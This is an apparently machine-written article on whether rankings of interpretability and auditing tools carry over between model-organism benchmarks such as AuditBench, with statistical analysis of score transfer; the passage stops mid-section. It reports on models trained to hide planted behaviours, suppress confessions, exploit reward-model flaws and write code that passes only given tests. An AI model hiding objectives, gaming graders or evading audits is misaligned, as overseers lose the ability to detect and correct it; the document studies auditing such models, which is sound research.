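# Whether interpretability method rankings carry over from one benchmark to another

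## What is ranked, and when a ranking carries over

Interpretability methods use a language model's internals or behaviour to explain why the model acts as it does. Researchers increasingly rank these methods by their scores on the same test. Most often the test is a model that someone has trained to hide a known behaviour, so that there is a right answer to check against. Because the behaviour is already known, the ranking is mainly useful if it also holds beyond that test.

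A method's score can fail to carry over from one model to another, even when both have learned the same behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They examined the models with the logit lens, a tool that turns a network's intermediate computations into a list of likely words. On average, submarine-related words took up 0.687 of the probability in a model that had learned the habit from example conversations, but 0.034 in one that had learned it from data blended into its ordinary training.

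The habit was about equally strong in both. The model with the weak reading mentioned submarines on 80.5% of military prompts and the model with the strong reading on 75.2%, against 20.7% before any of this training. A reading of 0.034 is weak rather than zero, and an attentive auditor might still have noticed it. But the score fell twentyfold when the way of planting the habit changed. One layer earlier in the same two networks the order even reverses, with readings of 0.003 for the model trained on conversations and 0.012 for the other. (Which layer to read is a choice inside the method, and the main results give the best of three layers.)

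### Model organisms and how researchers make them

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show a known behaviour so that they can test methods for finding it. Its training recipe consists of the training objective, the data, the amount of unrelated data mixed in, and the base model. Two recipes are especially common, and both are forms of fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model.

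Transcript distillation fine-tunes a model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 model organisms for comparing auditing tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to play an assistant with the behaviour and recorded 3,000 conversations with it. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the new model would behave normally elsewhere, and trained it on the assistant's side of all 6,000.

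Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated documents that describe a behaviour. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in a made-up assistant, PRISM-4. The documents describe how PRISM-4 acts rather than giving examples of its conversations. The trained model still acts that way when a prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

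The submarine model with the weak reading was trained in a less common way. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Szablewski and colleagues took the roughly 378,000 pairs from the DPO stage of an open model, OLMo 2, added about 7,000 pairs in which the better response mentioned submarines, and reran that stage. The model with the strong reading was trained on 1,040 examples, all of them about the planted habit. Such concentrated training may make the habit easier to detect, but real training is probably rarely so concentrated.

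Comparing recipes fairly requires holding the strength of the behaviour fixed. The expression rate measures this strength as the share of relevant prompts on which a model organism shows its trained behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted learning rates and amounts of data until the rates for each behaviour roughly matched across recipes. They note that models with equal rates may still behave differently, so differences in behaviour could explain some of the gap in readings.

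### The methods

White-box methods need access to a model's internals, and black-box methods need only its inputs and outputs. Most of the white-box methods here work on activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

- The logit lens reads intermediate activations as if they were the model's final output, to see which words get a high probability.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, to which researchers then attach labels. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, studied a model trained to exploit flaws in the automatic grader behind its rewards. They found one feature that was active where the model did so, for instance where it wrote needless decimal places or recommended films out of nowhere.
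- Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change what it does. The vector can come from the difference between activations on honest and dishonest answers, or between a trained model and the original.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's own training matters: *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on a model with a hidden concept often became worse at recovering that very concept.
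- Model diffing compares a trained model with the model that training started from. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracted one model's activations from the other's on the first few tokens of random text. Steering with that difference produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

Diffing can be combined with other methods and can greatly change their results. The submarine reading of 0.687 came from applying the logit lens to a difference between two models. The reading for submarine words was only about 0.00001 when the lens was applied to the trained model alone, at the same layer. An auditor who has no earlier version of the model to compare with is in effect using a different tool, so a ranking should list the logit lens with diffing and without it as separate entries.

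A ranking of methods also requires a common scale. Szablewski and colleagues measured the logit lens by probability, activation oracles by how often an investigator identified the behaviour, and steering by a relevance grade from 1 to 5. The person or program scoring the logit lens output knew the answer in advance, while the investigator working from oracle or steering output did not. These scores can be used to compare organisms within each method, but not to determine which method is best.

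The usual way to put very different tools on a common scale is to give each one to an investigator agent, a language model that examines a target model with a given set of tools and reports what it finds. The score is how often the agent names the right behaviour, and uplift is how much better it does with a tool than without it. The score therefore also depends on how well the agent uses each tool.

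### Four things called generalisation

Researchers can mean different things when they say a result "generalises". The most modest claim is that it holds for new behaviours when the recipe and base model stay fixed. For example, the planted habit might change from mentioning submarines to recommending Italian food. A tool can fail here because some behaviours are harder than others to describe with a word or a feature label.

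In generalisation to new training recipes, the behaviour stays the same but the way it was trained into the model changes, as in the submarine case. In generalisation to new base models, the starting network changes, while the behaviour and as much of the recipe as possible stay the same.

These can be hard to tell apart in practice. Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its grader. They tried a black-box technique, third-person sampling, in which the auditor writes the opening of a text about "the assistant" and the model continues it. This revealed something about the objective in 11.4% of samples. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues recreated the model on a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was close to zero. The training recipe had also changed, from reinforcement learning to DPO. The technique worked on the replica until a final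 round of training against confessions, so this is at least partly a failure to carry over to a new recipe.

Auditors of real systems care about generalisation to behaviour that nobody planted. This is the hardest kind of generalisation to test, because there is no known answer to check against. Unplanted behaviour may also differ in kind from planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge in *AuditBench* that their organisms are narrow fine-tunes, and that behaviour which emerges more diffusely in training may be harder to find. Success on new planted behaviours, however many, would not rule this out.

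### A model of the scores

A simple statistical model makes "carrying over" precise. Let y_ij be the score of method i on benchmark j, and write

y_ij = μ + m_i + b_j + x_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the mean of all scores, m_i is how far method i scores above or below the average method across benchmarks, and b_j is how easy benchmark j is. The method-by-benchmark interaction, x_ij, is the part of method i's score that is specific to benchmark j. The noise, e_ij, would change if someone reran the same test.

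Ranking transfer is the degree to which the order of methods on one benchmark matches their order on another. To see what governs it, take two benchmarks and correlate their scores across methods. The mean and the benchmark's ease are the same for every method on a benchmark, so they move all its scores together and cannot affect the correlation. Suppose the remaining terms are independent of one another, and that interaction and noise are also independent from one benchmark to the next. Then the two lists of scores have only m_i in common, and their covariance is Var(m). Each list has a variance of Var(m) + Var(x) + Var(e). If these variances are equal on both benchmarks, dividing covariance by variance gives

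expected correlation = Var(m) / (Var(m) + Var(x) + Var(e))

With invented variances of 4 for methods, 6 for interaction and 2 for noise, the correlation between scores on the two benchmarks is 4/12, or 0.33, which is weak. A method that scores two standard deviations above average on one benchmark should score only about two thirds of a standard deviation above average on the other. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two methods picked at random keep their order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

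Noise matters less in this example than one might expect. Reliability is how closely a score repeats when the same thing is measured again. In the model, it is the correlation between two runs of the same benchmark. The interaction term is the same in both runs, so it counts toward reliability, which is (4 + 6)/12, or 0.83. A benchmark can therefore give repeatable scores but still poorly predict results on another benchmark.

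Unreliable scores pull an observed correlation towards zero, an effect that the psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904. The observed correlation equals the correlation between noise-free scores times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Here the noise-free correlation is 4/10, or 0.40, and the square root is 0.83, so the observed correlation is 0.33. Repeating both benchmarks endlessly would raise it only to 0.40.

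If the variances are instead 4, 0 and 8, the expected correlation is again 0.33, but there is no interaction, and enough repetition would bring the correlation close to 1. So a low correlation between two benchmarks does not by itself show whether the methods are good at different things or the scores are just noisy. Finding out requires repeating the measurements and deciding what counts as a repeat. Rerunning the investigator captures one source of noise. A tool that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points over 16 runs on one target. Retraining the organism captures another source. When Szablewski and colleagues reshuffled the data and retrained their organisms that hold false beliefs about cake baking, the scores barely changed in most cases. This is only partly reassuring, because most scores on this behaviour were already low and had little room to change.

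The assumptions behind the formula can fail. In particular, benchmarks built in similar ways probably share some of their interaction. Suppose that 4 of the 6 units of interaction variance belong to the training recipe and recur on every benchmark that uses it. Two benchmarks with the same recipe then correlate at (4 + 4)/12, or 0.67, while two with different recipes correlate at 0.33. A developer who checks a ranking only on benchmarks similar to the original will find the higher correlation and may well mistake it for the general one. Equal variances are also a strong assumption. On a benchmark so hard that every method scores near zero, the scores vary too little for a ranking to carry over reliably.

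### Order of methods and order of test models

Much of the evidence on this subject is about how test models rank, and it is easy to misread as evidence about how methods rank. An invented example shows the difference.

| | Organism P | Organism Q |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Method B | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Method A beats method B on both organisms, so the ranking of methods carries over perfectly. The order of the organisms reverses, though, with P easier to read using method A and Q easier using method B. If A's score of 0.5 on Q and B's score of 0.2 on P were swapped, P would be easier with either method, but the ranking of methods would reverse, with A winning on P and B winning on Q.

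In the score model, reversals of test models and reversals of methods both come from interaction. A reversal of test models is therefore evidence of interaction and gives some reason to doubt that method rankings are stable, but it does not establish that any ranking of methods changed. When Szablewski and colleagues report that rankings rarely transfer, they mean rankings of training recipes by how legible the resulting models are. A method far better than its rivals at everything would come first throughout their data, even if the order of the recipes changed.

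A tool's benefit can also disappear without changing the ranking. In *AuditBench*, white-box tools helped the investigator somewhat on one group of document-trained models and hardly at all on the matching transcript-trained models. That difference matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to use such tools, but the tools could still rank in the same order in both groups.

### How little a short list can show

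Two statistics are standard for comparing rankings. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. For n methods without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of methods in the same order on both benchmarks minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both statistics range from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings.

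If five methods keep their order from one benchmark to the next, except that two neighbours swap places, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs of methods keep their order and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. By both measures, the ranking appears to carry over very well.

Five methods can be ranked in only 120 orders. If the rankings on the two benchmarks were unrelated, all 120 would be equally likely. The identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours give a Spearman's rho of 0.9 or more, and another five orders give −0.9 or less. The exact two-sided p-value for a rho of 0.9 is therefore 10/120, or about 0.083, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. With four methods, even perfect agreement gives 2/24, the same 0.083, so no result on four methods could be significant at that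 threshold.

Disagreement between two rankings of a short list of methods proves just as little. With five methods, an observed rank correlation (rho) of zero is compatible with a true correlation almost anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9.

Studies in this field compare few methods. *AuditBench* compares 13 tool configurations, which is many by current standards, and with 13 items a rank correlation (rho) has to reach about 0.56 to pass the 0.05 significance threshold. Several of the 13 are variants of one another, so the effective number is probably lower. Detecting a true correlation of 0.33 with 80% power would take nearly 70 methods. Adding test models makes each method's score more precise and reliable, but it doesn't add methods to the comparison. Studies with many benchmarks can provide more information by directly estimating the interaction between method and benchmark.

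### Validity

A ranking that carries over from one benchmark to another may still not carry over to anything an auditor cares about, because both benchmarks could share the same flaw. Psychologists have long had this problem with mental tests, and their terms for it apply here.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance on something else of interest. For an auditing tool, that might be whether the tool helps find a fault that nobody planted in a system about to be deployed. Intermediate outcomes, such as whether the tool helps an investigator agent, are easier to check, but a score can fail to predict even these. Sheshadri and colleagues found in *AuditBench* that tools that did well in standalone tests often failed to help the agent.

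Construct validity is whether a score measures the quality it is named after. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), for qualities such as anxiety or intelligence that no single outcome can define. They argued that researchers must state how the quality should relate to other things they can observe, then check whether the scores fit those predictions. A good correlation with one other measure is only part of that evidence.

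One simple check is that a score for finding a secret should stay low when that secret is absent. Szablewski and colleagues used the judge for one behaviour to grade models trained on a different behaviour, and set a noise floor from the resulting scores. SAE scores on prompts unrelated to the behaviour mostly did not exceed this floor, so they left SAEs out of their main comparison.

It is harder to establish what a high score measures. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Finding the traces that Minder and colleagues report falls well short of this understanding. The traces appear on random text and resemble the fine-tuning data,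 so a tool could score well by recovering the subject of that data. Seeing "submarine" in an activation difference is a useful clue to what the model was trained on, but it is not enough to predict which conversations will lead the model to mention submarines, and the logit-lens score does not measure that ability.

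## The case for ranking tools on varied model organisms

After auditing a real system, researchers usually cannot tell how much they missed, because nobody knows everything that was there. People who build auditing benchmarks avoid this problem by planting the behaviour themselves. They can then mark each audit right or wrong, repeat it and change one thing at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues hope this will make auditing a "quantitative, iterative science". They also think that a single planted behaviour is far too few, and an earlier exercise with just one model helps to explain why.

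### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran that exercise and described it in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team secretly gave a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a bad objective. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, another AI that scores their answers in place of a human judge. The team invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, and trained the chatbot on documents that presented these flaws as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reasons. It also exploited the other five, so it had probably learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

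Four other teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Each received one example of its odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded, and the key step for them was finding the small part of the training data that discussed flawed reward models. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

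The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features until one led to the documents about reward models. Anthropic later found that a plain semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, turned up the relevant documents just as well from the same sentence. The SAE still did better on another kind of query. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, features about reward-model flaws were active, while a search using the omelette recipe found only more recipes.

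The auditing game could not rank these tools, because the teams differed in their members and their access to data, and they combined several techniques. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. A team can also play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues removed this limit by replacing the human teams with language-model agents, which can start afresh each time.

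Even unlimited repeats on one benchmark could not separate a method's general quality from its interaction with that benchmark. The semantic search result suggests that the interaction could have been large here, since the training data included documents that explicitly described the flaws the model exploited. A tool that is good at surfacing training text would do well on this model, but might do much worse on a model that learned a bad aim by trial and error.

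### How AuditBench works

*AuditBench* addresses this by using many targets and varying how they are made. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations. Others need a trigger. For example, a model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B by both methods described earlier, transcript distillation and synthetic document fine-tuning.

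After the first stage of training, the models confessed too readily. In the benchmark's first release, in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. A model that admits its secret when asked is a poor stand-in for one that hides it, so the team added a second stage of training. An automated interrogator elicited confessions, and another language model rewrote the responses to remove the admissions.

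The team trained the target on these rewritten responses using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate them, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, with the original confessions as the bad ones. KTO worked better, and in the first release it reduced confession rates to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for transcript-trained ones.

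The team combined two ways of instilling each of 14 behaviours with two ways of suppressing confessions, which produced 56 models in four groups of 14. Every behaviour appears once in each group, so differences between groups cannot come from one group having easier behaviours. To check that the behaviours had survived training, the team put each model through 50 scenarios and had a language model score its responses from 1 to 10. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

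The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, running as an agent. It can always chat with the target and write its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This is the default configuration. Each of the other 12 adds one tool:

- Four are black-box tools. The agent can write the opening words of the target's reply (prefilling), have the target write the user's messages (user sampling), or have it continue raw text with no chat format (text completion). It can also read the results of Petri, an automated auditing program.
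- Three are scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs, and the agent gets all the results at once.
- Five are white-box tools: the logit lens, an SAE, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. Honesty steering uses the difference between honest and deceptive answers. Prefill steering uses the difference between responses that begin with a confession-seeking prefill and responses that begin with a bland one.

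After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must submit ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The team ran each configuration 16 times on each target, for a total of 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 overall. The scoring is generous because the agent succeeds even if nine of its guesses are wrong. Someone auditing a real system would still have to work out which of the ten was right.

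### Overall scores and scores by recipe

Across all 56 models, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with scaffolded text completion, 35.5% with no extra tool and 22.3% with honesty steering. These gaps are much too large to be due to chance variation between runs. With 896 runs, the standard error of each score is at most about 1.7 percentage points, so the lead of scaffolded text completion over the default agent is roughly ten times the standard error of the difference. For this mix of models and this investigator, scaffolded text completion is better than no extra tool. Few earlier comparisons of auditing tools had enough data to support even this limited conclusion.

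The picture changes when the scores are split by training recipe.

| Behaviour instilled by | Confessions suppressed by | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | close to zero |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

In the easiest group, shown in the first row, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Results varied widely within this group. Honesty steering scored 11 points below the default agent, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. Across all four groups, the white-box tools' gains and losses roughly cancel out. They would seem helpful to someone who tested only on the first group and harmful to someone who tested only on the last.

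Tools that read activations lost their advantage under KTO. This is a little surprising because training against confession targets a model's outputs, so these tools might be expected to hold up better than tools that rely on conversation.

Black-box tools also did poorly on the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with KTO. Nine of the 12 tools did worse there than no tool, and none beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion, the overall winner, leads the default by 22.5 points on average over four groups of equal size. Since its lead on the hardest group is at most 2.1 points, its lead on the other three must average at least (4 × 22.5 − 2.1)/3, or about 29 points. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool is particularly effective on document-trained models, which learned their behaviour from raw text, the same format the tool has them produce.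 Half of the models in *AuditBench* are document-trained, and the tool's lead would probably be smaller on a benchmark with fewer of them.

Sheshadri and colleagues chart each tool's results on each target but do not report a rank correlation between groups, which would help show whether the order of the tools changed as well as the size of their benefits. They do describe most of the 12 tools as useful on the easiest group, which means that at least seven beat the default agent there. At most three did on the hardest group, so at least four tools beat the default agent on the easiest group but not on the hardest.

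*AuditBench*'s most quoted result, that tools which help on easy models often hurt on hard ones, is compatible with an almost unchanged ranking. Suppose the only changes are that the default agent rises four places and four tools each fall by one. Then four of the 78 pairs among the 13 configurations are reversed, and Kendall's tau is (74 − 4)/78, or 0.90. The squared rank differences sum to 16 + 4 = 20, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 120/2184, or 0.95. These are the highest values that the published figures allow, and the true correlations may be far lower. Without the default agent, the 12 tools could even be in exactly the same order.

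A ranking on the hardest group would also be unreliable. The average success rate there is 22.2%, and each configuration has 224 runs, so the standard error could be as high as 2.8 points for a score and 3.9 points for the difference between two tools. A lead of 2.1 points could easily be chance. If tools score this close together, a low correlation with another group would be hard to interpret.

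The first set of KTO models also had a fault. After the first experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they had not planted, and found that targets sometimes carried on past the end of their reply and made up the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost always with KTO models. The cause was a data error that made a user's message the text to be learned in about 11% of the KTO training pairs. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

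The correction served as an unplanned test of the results. The default agent scored about 37% before it and 35.5% after, and scaffolded text completion, one of the two best tools before it, scored 58.0% after. The main findings did not depend on the fault. However, the models had passed the original checks on behaviour and confession, and the problem was found only because someone read their outputs.

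### Did tuning favour the easy models?

The differences between groups may also come from how the tools were tuned. Most of them have settings, such as how strongly to steer or which SAE features to discard as noise. Running the full agent for every setting would have been too expensive, so the team developed the tools on 12 models, using quicker checks of whether a tool's output contained useful evidence. These models covered six behaviours, each instilled in both ways, but all 12 were trained against confession with SFT and none with KTO. Perhaps the tools fail on KTO models because nobody adjusted them for those models.

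If tuning were the whole story, white-box tools should have done about equally well on both SFT groups, since each supplied six of the 12 models. But they helped on the document-trained group and hardly at all on the transcript-trained one. So the method of instilling the behaviour probably matters in itself. (The tuning could still have favoured document-trained models indirectly, if those were the ones where the tools had some signal to improve.)

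The gap between SFT and KTO is harder to settle, because tuning and a real effect of KTO would produce the same result. A fair test would tune the tools again on some KTO models and then score them on the rest. A simpler test would compare the six tuned behaviours with the other eight within the easiest group. The results that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail give some reason to suspect that tuning matters. Their best example of a white-box success is a model that quietly argues against AI regulation, which is one of the six behaviours used for tuning. The default agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle.

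That single behaviour noticeably raises the average. The two tools gained 7 and 13 runs out of 16, or 44 and 81 percentage points. Averaged over 14 behaviours and five white-box tools, this comes to (44 + 81)/70, or about 1.8 of the 6.7 points that white-box tools gained on the easiest group. No white-box tool helped with contextual optimism, which was not a tuning behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling, however, found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, because the target kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. Two behaviours are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that tuning explains some of the white-box gain. Reporting tuned and untuned behaviours separately would be an easy improvement.

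### The tool-to-agent gap

The quick checks used for tuning are small benchmarks too. They are the standalone tests mentioned earlier, which often failed to predict whether a tool would help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it occurs even when the target models stay the same.

The team used two such checks, which they call static evaluations because no agent is involved. In the single-turn evaluation, a language model sees all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the strong-evidence evaluation, a language model that already knows the behaviour judges whether each piece of output would put an auditor on the right track. A target counts as a success if at least 10% of the pieces would. The second task is easier because the model knows the answer when it looks for clues.

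A tool can only help an agent that uses it. In two thirds of runs, agents with access to plain text completion never called it. On the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably uncovered, the agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. Both versions use the same technique, and much of the difference comes from a helper model in the scaffolded version doing the work that the agent neglected.

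Tools can also lead agents to abandon better habits. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. Honesty steering made targets confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up the false leads. On the easiest group, the agent scored 5 points lower with Petri than with no tool, and 11 points lower with honesty steering.

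Sometimes the agent had the right clue and still missed the answer. One target had learned to write code that passes only the specific tests it is given. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong hint for an investigator who knows what to look for, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of following it up. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a target's steadily rising enthusiasm, and the agent attributed it to sycophancy.

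Even the two static evaluations, in which no agent uses the tool, can rank variants of the same tool differently. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* describes a test of natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words and then try to rebuild the activations from those words. The tool produces far too much text to pass on in full, so some of it has to be selected. Selecting at random gave the best results on the single-turn evaluation, while selecting by how well the words reproduced the activation did better on the strong-evidence one. Some of these scores are noisy because there were only five runs per model, but a developer who used one evaluation to choose a variant might well choose the wrong one for the other.

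It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the tools and how much from the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues think it may narrow as agents improve. That seems likely, because in several of the failures a small model ignored a tool or misread a clue. A stronger agent might gain a lot from an SAE and very little from scaffolding. The *AuditBench* ranking is therefore specific to Claude Haiku 4.5, and someone should repeat the comparison with a stronger agent before relying on it.

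### New methods on the same models

Other groups have since tested methods on *AuditBench*. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights that lets a model report what it has learned to do. The method outperformed all the earlier white-box and black-box tools. The comparison is reasonably direct because the test used *AuditBench*'s standard investigator agent.

Another new method shows how much an overall score can depend on one recipe. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, start from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. For each weight matrix, they use singular value decomposition (SVD) to write this difference as a sum of simple pieces,

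ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where u and v are directions and each σ, called a singular value, gives the size of its piece, starting with the largest. SVD rank truncation keeps the first piece and throws the rest away.

The idea came from the *AuditBench* models. A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, so a matrix with singular values of 10, 4 and 2 has a stable rank of 120/100, or 1.2. Most of the weight differences had stable ranks between 1 and 2, which means that the largest component accounted for at least half of the sum of squares. The group's longer write-up, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, suggests that the largest component might hold the planted behaviour and the smaller ones the training against confession. Dropping the smaller components would then leave a model that still has the behaviour but no longer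 hides it. The write-up calls this speculative, and there is no strong theoretical reason why training should separate the two this way.

To test the method, the group gave each truncated model 15 prompts seeking a confession and passed the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses. The method succeeded on 85–98% of attempts with document-trained models and 18–38% with transcript-trained ones. If these ranges give the scores for the SFT and KTO groups within each recipe, the average over all four groups is about 60%. The write-up describes this as the highest mean of any tool on the benchmark, but an auditor wouldn't see a rate near 60% on either type of model. The method nearly solves the task on document-trained models but does no better than ordinary prompting on transcript-trained ones.

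The write-up offers a sensible explanation for the split. At best, truncation restores the model as it was before it learned not to confess. At that stage, by the write-up's figures, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models only 10.5%. Documents that describe a behaviour teach a model to talk about it, whereas transcripts that show it mostly teach the model to do it. If this is right, truncation's success depends on a side effect of training test models on documents. Its high scores on document-trained models with KTO still suggest that KTO leaves the behaviour recoverable from the weights, even where the *AuditBench* white-box tools did worse than no tool.

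The group also tried the method on the model from the 2025 auditing game, whose weight differences have much higher stable ranks. Keeping one piece revealed none of the 52 flaws. Keeping two or three pieces revealed three flaws, and with three pieces the investigator began to suspect that reward models were involved. This was a brief experiment on one model, but a method with a high benchmark score needs this kind of check.

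SVD rank truncation should be ranked with caution for two further reasons. It requires the original model, which the other *AuditBench* tools do not, and it used GPT-5, while they used Claude Haiku 4.5. A companion method, adversarial decoding, does not require the original model. It compares the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities with those of a reference model and exaggerates the differences, which brings out words the fine-tuned model has learned to avoid. Naphade and colleagues report that it performs as well as SVD truncation, and that a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference when the original is unavailable.

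### What the builders conclude

*AuditBench* varies more than any single-model test can, but its four groups of models still share a lot. All 56 models in the main results come from the same base model, play the same fictional assistant, and learned their behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which can leave readable traces. A tool could do well on all four groups by exploiting these shared features and then fail on other models.

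Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Nobody yet knows which recipe best matches the difficulty of auditing a future frontier model, so they advise remaining uncertain and testing each tool on many different kinds of target. They warn that a benchmark built around one recipe could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

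## The case that scores depend on how the organism was trained

Both training recipes in *AuditBench* use narrow fine-tuning, or fine-tuning on data about a single subject or behaviour. There is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model that ordinary training does not, which could make these models unusually easy to interpret.

### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Much of this evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Minder and colleagues ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage and averaged the difference at each position j:

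δ_j = average over passages of (h_j in the fine-tuned model − h_j in the original)

Averaging tends to cancel out changes that depend on a passage's topic, leaving a constant shift that the fine-tuned model shows on any text. In narrowly fine-tuned models, this shift indicates the subject of the training data.

Besides steering with the shift, they read it with a technique called Patchscope. This inserts the shift vector into a prompt of repeated pairs, such as "cat → cat, tree → tree", so that the model completes the pattern with a word for what the vector represents. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the top word was "Culinary". For one trained to give risky financial advice, the list included "stocks" and "investments". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject.

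An investigator agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. It identified the broad objective for 91% of them using the Patchscope and steering results and five prompts to the models. An agent without those results managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. But for document-trained models, naming the subject counted as a success, so the answer "cake baking" passed even if it included none of the false facts. On a stricter standard that required specific details, the two agents' rates were 30% and 1%. The shift is much more useful for finding the subject than for finding the behaviour.

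Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they removed the shift. Let P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖² be the projection onto its direction. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

which takes the part along δ from the original model and leaves the rest alone. In all three models they tested, this made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was hard to interpret because replacing activations along almost any direction disrupted it.

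Chat training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, left little or no readable trace in the same analysis. This is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because chat training has no single subject for the words to match. In a better comparison, Minder and colleagues subtracted a raw model's activations from those of a chat model that had also learned false facts. The difference included the effects of all the chat training, yet the agent found the planted subject about as well as before. The traces can also be found without access to activations. *Diff Mining* compares the two models' scores for possible next words, and the words that fine-tuning promoted or suppressed reveal its subject even on unrelated text.

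One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added up to 80,000 passages of web text. Adding one passage for every ten documents substantially weakened the traces. With equal numbers of passages and documents, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the mark for naming the subject in any setting. But mixing could also weaken what the model learned. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the trace and reduced the model's belief in the false facts. When they mixed chat data into the harmful-advice training data, the harmful behaviour mostly remained, and so did part of the trace.

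These results don't show whether a mixed model is harder to interpret because the trace is gone or because there is less behaviour to find. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing models that show the behaviour equally strongly.

### One behaviour, seven recipes

Szablewski and colleagues make this comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery*. Besides the submarine habit, they planted a preference for Italian food and eight false beliefs about cakes, including that butter should come straight from the freezer.

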